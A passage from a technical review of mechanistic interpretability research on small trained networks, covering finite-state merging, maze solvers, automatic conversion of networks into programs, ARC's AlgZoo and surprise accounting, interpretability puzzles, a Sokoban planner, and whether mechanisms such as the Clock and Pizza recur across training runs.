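They explain this by treating each distinct pattern of activations as a state and recording which state follows when the network reads a 0 or a 1. Early in training there are few states and the outputs are arbitrary. As the network fits the data, the states spread out into a tree with a separate branch for each string, which amounts to a lookup table. Then states begin to merge. When two strings lead to the same activations, the network responds identically to whatever input follows. Once enough states have merged, every step from an existing state leads to another existing state,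 so the network is now a finite-state machine whose behaviour is determined for strings of any length. The smallest machine that does this task has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1.

All 103,460 pairs of strings that merged required the same answers whatever came next, so merging never reduced the network's accuracy. The theory also predicts that merging happens only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. This case is as strong as the circular method, and here extrapolation and inspection agree. However, keeping track of odd and even is an unusually easy task for this purpose, because it needs only two memory states.

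Results on mazes, a harder task, are more mixed. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, retested two networks that earlier teams had trained on 9-by-9 mazes. With 3,000 steps, one network solved every larger maze in the test, up to 99 by 99. This result alone would suggest that the network had learned to solve mazes.

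But none of the training mazes had loops, and the starting point was always in a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting points with more than one way out, the same network's accuracy on small mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Adding loops made accuracy fall rapidly, and extra steps did not help.

The network's failures on mazes with loops suggest which method it uses. Dead-end filling is a simple method that blocks off every dead end, then the new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. In a maze with loops, it leaves the loops in place along with the route, and the network's answers look the same. They agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes, including some where the method gives the wrong answer. Shared errors are especially good evidence, because two unrelated methods would seldom make the same ones. But the network often fails when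 the starting point has several exits, which dead-end filling handles correctly. The researchers conclude that the network has approximately learned this algorithm.

A network could therefore solve mazes larger than those it was trained on while using a method that breaks when a detail of the starting square changes. Including even a tiny fraction of mazes with loops in the training data dramatically improved accuracy on such mazes. Knutson and colleagues suspect that the retrained networks use a different procedure, but they have not been able to identify it. They also trained many other models and found no clear evidence of an algorithm in any of them.

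## How often are small trained networks fully understood?

If researchers choose a task before they know whether they can understand the trained network, their failures count as much as their successes. Several groups have done roughly this with small networks. An automatic method converted about half of one set of networks into working programs. By a much stricter standard, nobody seems to have explained a network with only 432 weights.

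### Turning networks into programs

The closest thing to a success rate comes from *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained a recurrent network on each of 62 tasks and tried to turn every network into a short Python program without human help. Each task converts one or two lists of whole numbers into another list. Some are trivial, such as repeating the number from three steps back, while others involve some calculation, such as adding two binary numbers.

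A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a set of activations that serves as its memory. The method first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. At each size, it trains five networks with different random seeds and accepts the size if one of them makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 examples. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same outputs, and training settles on an arbitrary one, so the method then rewrites the weights in a simpler standard form.

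The method then checks whether the hidden state stores whole numbers or bits. Suppose the state is a single activation that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Each value is 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, plus 0.2, so the network is probably storing those whole numbers. Finally, the method searches for short formulas that describe how the stored numbers change at each step and how they determine the output.

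In the network for binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two stored bits would produce. One bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry:

new digit = 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of those three are 1, otherwise 0

The program adds the way people do on paper, and Michaud and colleagues also proved that it correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network, whose activations might fall outside the four clusters on inputs unlike those in the test.

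The rewriting step is important for making the network understandable. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the method without this step produced a program with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483 and five complicated update rules. With the step, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs describe the network correctly, but few people would say they understood the network from the first program.

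The method succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks (52 percent), where success meant that its program got every answer right. The table groups the tasks by the kind of formula the method had to find.

| Kind of formula | Example | Tasks | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Sum of the last four numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Logical | Binary addition | 15 | 10 |
| Other | Largest number so far | 27 | 5 |
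| Outside the method's scope | Whether the input so far is a palindrome | 2 | 0 |

The overall success rate depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list, because the rates for different kinds vary widely. Michaud and colleagues kept up to six tasks from any group of similar ones, and the linear tasks include six sums that differ only in how many numbers they cover. Without the linear tasks, the success rate would be 15 of 44, or 34 percent.

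The researchers also selected the tasks in other ways. They wrote the list by hand and favoured tasks involving maximums, minimums, absolute values and majorities because they expected their networks to learn these easily. They dropped every task that no network learned perfectly, without saying how many there were. Dropping them made sense because the purpose was to test the conversion, not the training. But the rate therefore leaves out networks that do a task well but make a few mistakes, as most networks do. The search for the smallest network probably also made the remaining networks easier to read.

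Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Some networks stored whole numbers a little too noisily. For example, for the network that subtracts the previous number's absolute value from the current one's, the method recovered a table of the network's steps with a few wrong entries. Those errors made the search for a formula fail, though a person could have worked out the formula from the table. Other networks, such as those that report the most frequent number so far, relied on continuous quantities, while the method assumes that everything is discrete.

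Many of the failures were narrow, according to the researchers, and some reflect the method more than the networks. The method failed on a task whose answer alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the input. It also handled addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, although modular addition is the best-understood algorithm in the field. False positives should be rare because the programs come from the networks' own hidden states and have to be perfect. The 52 percent is therefore best read as a lower limit on the share of these 62 networks whose mechanism a person could follow.

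### AlgZoo

People also struggle to fully understand some networks this small. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, released a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, described in *AlgZoo*. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. Its researchers could not fully explain the next largest one they worked on at length, which has 432.

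These networks were also selected, but for difficulty, because ARC released them as hard test cases for people who hope to reverse-engineer networks completely. Most published cases were selected because they were easy to understand. Still, language models can easily do the tasks these networks perform, and ARC argues that anyone who wants to understand a language model completely must first be able to understand networks of a few hundred parameters easily.

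ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. At each step, the network updates its hidden state:

new state = ReLU(recurrent weights × old state + input weight × new number)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the network reads the last number, a set of output weights turns the state into a score for each position in the list, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with *d* neurons and lists of *n* numbers has *d* input weights, *d*² recurrent weights and *nd* output weights. That makes 10 parameters for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

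### How the 10-parameter network works

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a version of this network by hand that always gets the answer right, and it shows what the trained network is approximately doing. Call the numbers *x* and *y* and the neurons A and B. After the first number, A holds *x* if it is positive and B holds −*x* if *x* is negative, so A − B always equals *x*. The second step gives

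A = ReLU(*y* − *x*), B = ReLU(*x* − *y*)

The first position then scores A − B, which is *y* − *x*, and the second scores B − A, which is *x* − *y*. For the numbers 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the positions score 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first.

The trained network's weights have the same signs as these but slightly different sizes. As a result, the second position's score minus the first's is *ax* − *by*, where *a* and *b* are positive but not always equal. ReLU divides the possible pairs of numbers into six regions, each with its own values of *a* and *b*. In four of these regions, the difference between *a* and *b* happens to favour the right answer. In the other two, *a* and *b* are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes a mistake only when *x* and *y* are almost the same.

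From this, ARC calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 times, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while estimating the rate as precisely by running the network would take tens of thousands of trials.

### Surprise accounting

For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its performance by reasoning from its weights, without extrapolating from examples. ARC judges such an estimate in two ways. The more practical way is to compare its accuracy with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice, some procedure can always at least match sampling. The second way, surprise accounting, is ARC's test of full understanding.

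Surprise is measured in bits. A yes-or-no fact with even odds carries one bit, and a one-in-2,048 coincidence carries 11. An explanation's total is the surprise of the facts it relies on plus whatever is still surprising once we accept it. Suppose a circuit of logic gates outputs "true" for all 256 of its possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin toss, the total is 256 bits. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an explanation based on the circuit's structure reduces the total to 23 bits.

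The table gives the accounts for the 10-parameter network.

| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a* and *b* is larger in four regions | 4 |
| The near-equality of *a* and *b* in two regions | About 22 |
| Anything left unexplained about the error rate | About 0 |
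| Total | About 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise of its explanation, in bits, is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training has to give the weights some unlikely properties for the network to work. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than training had to produce, it has probably missed a reason why some of them occur together.

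Nobody can directly measure how much optimisation training applied, and the storage size of the weights gives only a loose upper limit. ARC finds 40 bits plausible for this network because training probably had to make *a* and *b* nearly equal, and it concludes only that it can be "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding. Applying this standard therefore takes some judgement, though far less than rating whether a neuron makes sense.

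Surprise accounting also rules out explanations that merely list every case. Checking six regions one at a time is fine, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so a region-by-region account of a larger network would soon need more bits than its weights contain.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to avoid checking each region separately, and estimated its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but the analysis let the researchers build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

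The 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3 percent on lists of ten numbers. It is too large for the same approach, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Neurons 2 and 4 have no strong connections from the other 14, and together they keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 records how far the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not. With the numbers 3, 7 and 5, this gives approximately:

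| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. These values are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

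ARC then built a network by hand that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and it was right 99 percent of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network must work at least partly in a different way. Apart from the trained network's five understood neurons, most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The formulas for the five understood neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as more complicated neurons build on them.

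In much of the research on language models, formulas for five of 16 neurons, derived from the weights, would count as a good result. ARC considers this explanation incomplete because it cannot be used to calculate the network's accuracy of 95.3 percent.

To make progress measurable, ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck. An easy way to check for this is to add noise to the weights, which changes the accuracy, and measure how well the method does on average over many noisy versions.

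### Later attempts on the 432-parameter network

Several readers worked on the problem after ARC posted it on discussion forums. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and described the signals they receive from the hidden state in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. This description accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance (R² = 0.992), but only about 95 percent in some subsets of the data.

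This summarizes what the neurons do, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights make them do it. The reader had not examined ten other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it has to report.

Another reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so no small circuit seems to do the task on its own. He also found that setting every number except the two largest to zero makes the network 100 percent accurate, so its mistakes must come from interference by the smaller numbers.

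According to Keane, the network encodes its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. Once he knew which neurons were above zero at each step, he could treat the whole calculation as linear and analyse it with standard methods. Someone asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require working out from the weights which neurons are above zero, instead of observing this on examples. Keane replied that he was getting close.

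Nobody seems to have published such an estimate since. In a talk on August 31, 2026, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described the networks as uninterpreted. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposed matching sampling as a practical step toward full understanding, and said that even this could be surprisingly difficult.

### Casper's two puzzles

Stephen Casper set two puzzles in 2023 to see how well people would do on problems they had not picked. For each, he trained a network on labels that followed a secret rule, and solvers had to find the rule and explain how the network worked. The two researchers who solved both spent about 24 working hours on each, plus a few days on further tests and writing up. They recovered the rule for the first network, a small image classifier.

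The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorts pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. The secret rule divides a grid of all 12,769 pairs into regions with straight and curved borders. The network classifies 98.6 percent of the pairs correctly. The two researchers found that most of its answers depend on two quantities, each the sum of a learned value for the first number and a learned value for the second. If both quantities exceed a threshold, the network assigns the pair to one class, and otherwise to the other.

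The learned values did not follow any formula the researchers could identify. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes on the grid in compressed form and filled in the gaps without ever learning the secret rule, so nobody could recover the rule from it. To test this account, they replaced all the activations that should not matter under it with activations from other inputs. The network still gave the same answer 94 percent of the time.

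Casper accepted the solution with reservations. He saw it as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn something like a program, an idea he attributes to cherry-picking. He also noted that the solution did not explain why the network makes most of its mistakes near the curved borders.

A third researcher later spent about a month on the same network and came to a different view. In this account, the network learns the pattern of each row of the grid, such as one class on the left and the other on the right, and then approximates where the class changes. Four of the 1,024 MLP neurons reproduced 98.7 percent of the network's answers, though the researcher chose them deliberately.

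The first solution treated the attention heads as a source of noise. When the third researcher held all eight heads at their average attention, the network gave its usual answer on 92.9 percent of pairs. Letting one head vary raised this to 97.1 percent, so that head was doing something useful. Both accounts predict most of the network's answers, and the third researcher conceded that even the second might be wrong. Knowing the rule that produced the training labels was not enough to establish how the network works.

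### Larger networks, looser standards

The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, now sets puzzles of this kind as well. Its *Mech Interp Puzzles* lists two from before the lab's 2026 summer break. The first, *Max of List* (2026), used two transformers that find the largest number in a list. The second used a transformer that reads ten letters, each from *a* to *j*, and outputs the number of different letters. The lab does not seem to have published how many people attempted either puzzle, so the success rates are unknown.

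There is a detailed public solution to the second puzzle, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* (2026). The network has 9,600 parameters, with two layers of four attention heads and no MLPs, and it makes no mistakes on held-out sequences. Its second-layer heads divide up the alphabet:

| Letters | How the network counts them |
| --- | --- |
| *b* | One head attends to *b* if it is there and to the start of the sequence if not; the difference adds one to the count |
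| *f* | A second head does the same for *f*, but falls back on other letters |
| *a*, *d*, *g*, *h* | First-layer heads mark later positions to show which of these have appeared; a third head reads the marks near the end |
| *c*, *e*, *i*, *j* | Each one present reduces a fourth head's attention to the start of the sequence, which otherwise favours a low count |

The evidence for this division is strong. Replacing any second-layer head's output with its average reduces accuracy to zero on sequences that contain that head's letters and leaves accuracy at 100 percent on other sequences. For the third group, forcing the head to read the last suitable position gives 100 percent accuracy, while forcing it to read the first gives 0.2 percent.

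The network's four procedures are easy to follow, though odder than a programmer's method, which would treat all ten letters alike. The solution relies on observed attention and ablations and does not derive the perfect accuracy from the weights, so it would not meet ARC's standard as it stands.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a far more complicated behaviour. It studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after a wrong move. The researchers chose this network because earlier work had agreed that networks of this design plan ahead, so they had good reason to expect something worth finding.

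The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and labelled 75, or 78 percent. Fifty-nine of these, the path channels, store the planned routes of the boxes and the player. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square.

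Because the plan is visible in the activations, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds it. Some weights start short paths at the boxes and targets. Others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers also found these components in four other networks trained with different seeds.

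To test the labels, the researchers erased the information that groups of channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference is due to the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3 percent. Editing the box channels to make the network choose a different move worked 86.3 percent of the time. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked 99.7 percent of the time, which is less impressive because those channels feed almost directly into the output.

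In the most striking test, Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation to make the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solve a 40 by 40 level. They did this by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. This is only one level, but the result would be hard to explain if those weights did not extend paths. The researchers still describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 channels, and they did not try to calculate from the weights how many levels the network should solve.

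### How the standard changes the rate

People have studied seven of these networks by hand: three from AlgZoo, two from Casper, the letter counter and the Sokoban player. All seven have a tested account of how some of the network works. If researchers must also recover the rule behind the labels, one of Casper's two networks fails. Two of the three AlgZoo networks meet ARC's practical standard, matching the efficiency of sampling. One of the three fairly clearly meets ARC's test of full understanding, and a second perhaps does. Nobody seems to have applied either standard to the other four networks.

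The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a network can be understood. People can follow the letter counter, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as the network for finding the second-largest number, which ARC could not fully explain. One likely reason is that the letter counter's parts behave almost like switches, with a head attending entirely to one letter or not at all. The second-largest-number network has to compare quantities that can take any value, and an explanation must also account for its mistakes. Michaud and colleagues' method also failed on networks that stored continuous quantities, and they had already excluded every network that made mistakes.

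## Does the same mechanism appear when a network is trained again?

Most published mechanisms come from a single training run. Another run might produce a network that does the same job in a different way.

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. In the weak form, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

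In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah's team explained why this matters. If the strongest version of the hypothesis were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and recognise them across models. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that those stopped changing every year.

### A second way to add on a circle

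The small transformer that adds by turning numbers into angles is a good test case because its mechanism is well understood. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the known method, which the researchers call the Clock, while others used a previously undescribed method they named the Pizza.

The Clock and the Pizza both start by placing each number on a circle. The Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles. The Pizza only averages the two points, which gives their midpoint, inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, and the network computes which slice the midpoint is in.

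In the earlier example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. On the circle, 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, so their midpoint is in the direction of 231.4 degrees, with coordinates *x* = −0.56 and *y* = −0.70. The sum 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. The network therefore has to give the same answer for opposite directions. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 231.4 degrees is a full turn plus about 102.9 degrees, and twice 51.4 degrees is also about 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the number 2.

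A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Applied to the midpoint, this gives a new point with the coordinates

first = |*x*| − |*y*|

second = (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) / √2

A network can easily compute absolute values, because |*x*| is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). For 5 + 4, the new point is (−0.14, 0.79). The network then scores each candidate answer by how well its place on the circle lines up with this point, much as in the Clock. Answer 2 scores 0.81, answer 1 scores 0.53, answer 3 scores 0.47, and the rest score below zero.

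The Pizza has trouble with numbers that lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet. For example, 6 + 3 is also 2 modulo 7, but the two numbers are 154 degrees apart. The right answer still wins, but its lead over the next candidate shrinks from 0.27 to 0.07. The two methods therefore give different scores:

Clock score of *c* = cos(w(a + b − c))

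Pizza score of *c* ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. They removed all but one of the circles from a network they suspected of using the Pizza. The Pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The intact network makes no mistakes because it combines several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

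Their second test checks whether a network uses only the midpoint between the two numbers' points. If it does, a small change to either point should affect a score in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99.4 percent in the suspected Pizza network and 33.4 percent in a typical Clock network.

### How often each method appears

The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the "attention rate" from 0, where attention is constant, to 1, where it works as usual. Networks with low rates mostly learned the Pizza and those with high rates the Clock. The change between the two was fairly sharp and came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers obtained a Pizza network of width 1,024 even with ordinary attention, though it took several tries. One network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in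 training and later lost it.

Other small design choices also mattered. In simple networks without attention, the results changed radically when the researchers joined the two numbers' lists of values end to end instead of adding them.

Many networks used neither method in its pure form. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the shares for two, three and four layers were 10, 12 and 6 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks add for later work. Most of the circular networks clearly used either the Clock or the Pizza, but the paper plots the split without giving percentages.

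These shares depend on which networks the researchers trained. The researchers spread the attention rates evenly between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary transformers all have a rate of 1, so 34 percent is not an estimate for ordinary transformers. Their test for circles was also strict. It required an average score of 99.5 percent across the four main directions in which the numbers' representations vary, so a network with one clean circle and another pattern beside it would fail. Even so, someone who analysed one network from this collection and generalised to the rest would usually have been wrong.

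### Three accounts of the same kind of network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The 120 ways to shuffle five objects also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the combined shuffle, and concluded that the networks do this with matrices.

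Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a square matrix, which is a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the one for the combined shuffle. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them in the hidden layer. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest for the right candidate, because undoing it puts every object back where it started. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

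A group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any selection of them. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the logits that these two didn't explain reduced the loss by 70 percent. The researchers also recovered the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the hidden layer.

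Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each, and concluded that all 56 used this algorithm. But the networks varied in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds of the five-object task, networks most often learned two representations, usually the same pair, but some learned others or more than two. They took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

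Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

In their account, neurons help to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the object in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves the object to some place, and the answer is yes only if the second shuffle moves whatever is in that place to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

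| Place | Number added if the first shuffle moves the object from 1 to this place | Number added if the second shuffle moves the object from this place to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The numbers sum to zero only when the places match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to catch those cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, are enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that pass a given test form a coset, and other cosets correspond to other kinds of test.

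Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. When they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, so that the numbers no longer cancelled, accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs made no difference. They also replaced ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, with the absolute value, which doesn't. This should help if zero is the signal, and the loss did fall, even though the networks had never trained with absolute values. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

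The earlier evidence fits the coset account too. The answers to the 25 questions, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, are the entries of a 5 by 5 matrix for the combined shuffle. A researcher who looks for such a matrix in the hidden layer should therefore find it even if the network never multiplied two matrices. The logits also fit both accounts. For this matrix, the sum of the diagonal is the number of objects that the right answer and the candidate put in the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that the two share. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection.

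In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third account. Their "ρ-set circuit" uses sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute, so it combines parts of both earlier accounts. They also wrote compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than checking every input.

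These researchers had unusually good conditions. They could test every possible input, the networks were tiny, and mathematicians had studied the task for well over a century. The first account was still disputed within a year. Stander and colleagues say that even in this setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Chughtai and colleagues had this problem even though they retrained their networks. Researchers who misread one network will probably misread its retrained copies in the same way. Agreement between seeds shows that the measurements recur, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

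The choice of account can also change how much the networks seem to differ. Stander and colleagues found that circuits for the same kind of coset relied on different representations in different runs. Those runs learned different circuits according to the matrix account, but the same circuit according to the coset account.

### One algorithm behind the Clock and the Pizza

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, which would make modular addition better evidence for universality than it first appears. It describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says when a number's remainders are enough to identify it. For instance, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must be 8, though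 neither remainder alone would be enough to identify it.

The version in the networks is approximate because 59 is prime, so the numbers from 0 to 58 cannot be split into equal, evenly spaced sets. But a neuron whose activity rises and falls 15 times over the 59 numbers has a period of about 3.93, so if it is strongly active at one number, it is also strongly active four places to either side. Neurons with this frequency narrow the answer down to a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers. Neurons with other frequencies do the same with different spacings, and together they single out one answer. The paper shows this pattern in three neurons from one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, and a similar pattern in a Clock network.

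The Clock and the Pizza can both be real and still have this in common. But the shared description doesn't let us predict whether a network will be less sure about numbers that lie opposite each other, because that depends on whether it uses the Pizza. The description also rules out fewer possibilities, since many networks that add up waves of several frequencies would fit it.

### Attention heads in retrained language models

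With language models, it is harder even to say what "the same mechanism" means. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect the third head in one model to match the third head in another. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

| Kind of correspondence | What the mechanisms share |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
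| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometric arrangement in the weights or activations |

Trott treats functional similarity as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the other kinds of similarity as additional evidence. Induction heads do well by these criteria because they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always work together with heads that attend to the previous token.

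Trott studied those previous-token heads in the 36 Pythia networks, which come in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured what share of its attention each head gave to the preceding token in ten English stories. In all four sizes, specialised heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The training curves of two networks had an average correlation of 0.99 if they were the same size and 0.95 if they were not. In larger networks, the heads emerged slightly earlier and gave a larger share of their attention to the preceding token.

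The location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Each curve also tracked whichever head had the highest score at each point in training, so the results show only that every network has such a head. Trott did not test whether the head has the same effect on each network's predictions. Trott chose these heads because they are simple, and useful enough for predicting text that even small models should have them. Other mechanisms may therefore recur less reliably.

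Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a less basic task, telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. "Lamb", for example, means the meat in "marinated lamb" and the animal in "friendly lamb". In the main version of the smallest Pythia model, two heads in layer 3 attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling these heads made the model's representations of the nouns a worse match for people's judgements of how related the meanings are.

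Rivière and Trott then looked at nine more training runs of the same model. The ability developed at similar points in each run, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the relevant word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest, so someone who used one run to choose which heads to disable in another would often pick the wrong layer. The researchers disabled heads only in the main versions of the models, so they have not shown that the corresponding heads matter as much in the other runs.

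The heads' functions also seem to vary with model size. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the small model attended to "of" instead of "friendly", because it had mostly been attending to whichever word came before. In the model with 410 million parameters, several heads still attended to the relevant word when it was further away or was a different part of speech. Disabling heads did about 30 times less damage in this model than in the small one, possibly because other heads had similar functions.

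### Neurons, and circuits that nobody has checked

Individual neurons recur much less often than these heads. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons recurred across models.

This low figure doesn't mean that 95 percent of what the models learn is accidental, because two networks that represent features by directions across many neurons could have the same features without having any matching neurons. Researchers could look for matching features with sparse autoencoders instead, but *Position* points out that autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different features, so a mismatch between two networks' features might come from the autoencoders.

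Nobody knows how well most published circuits would recur. *Position* says that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a copy trained with another seed, or at an earlier stage of training. The Sokoban study is one exception, in which researchers found the same components in four other networks. One obstacle is that developers rarely release several training runs of the same model, so this kind of research depends on a few collections such as Pythia.

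Good test scores can't replace these checks. *Position* cites research on networks close to the point where an ability emerges. Chance differences between training runs sort these networks into clusters that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. Two copies could therefore do equally well on familiar inputs but fail on different unfamiliar ones.

### Which level of description recurs

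A coarse description of a network is more likely to hold after retraining than a detailed one. Retrained networks usually show the same behaviour, though researchers sometimes guarantee this by discarding the runs that fail, as Zhong and colleagues did. In simple cases, such as attending to the previous token, the networks also have parts that do the same job. Those parts tend to be at a similar depth, though not reliably in the same layer, and the exact wiring is seldom the same.

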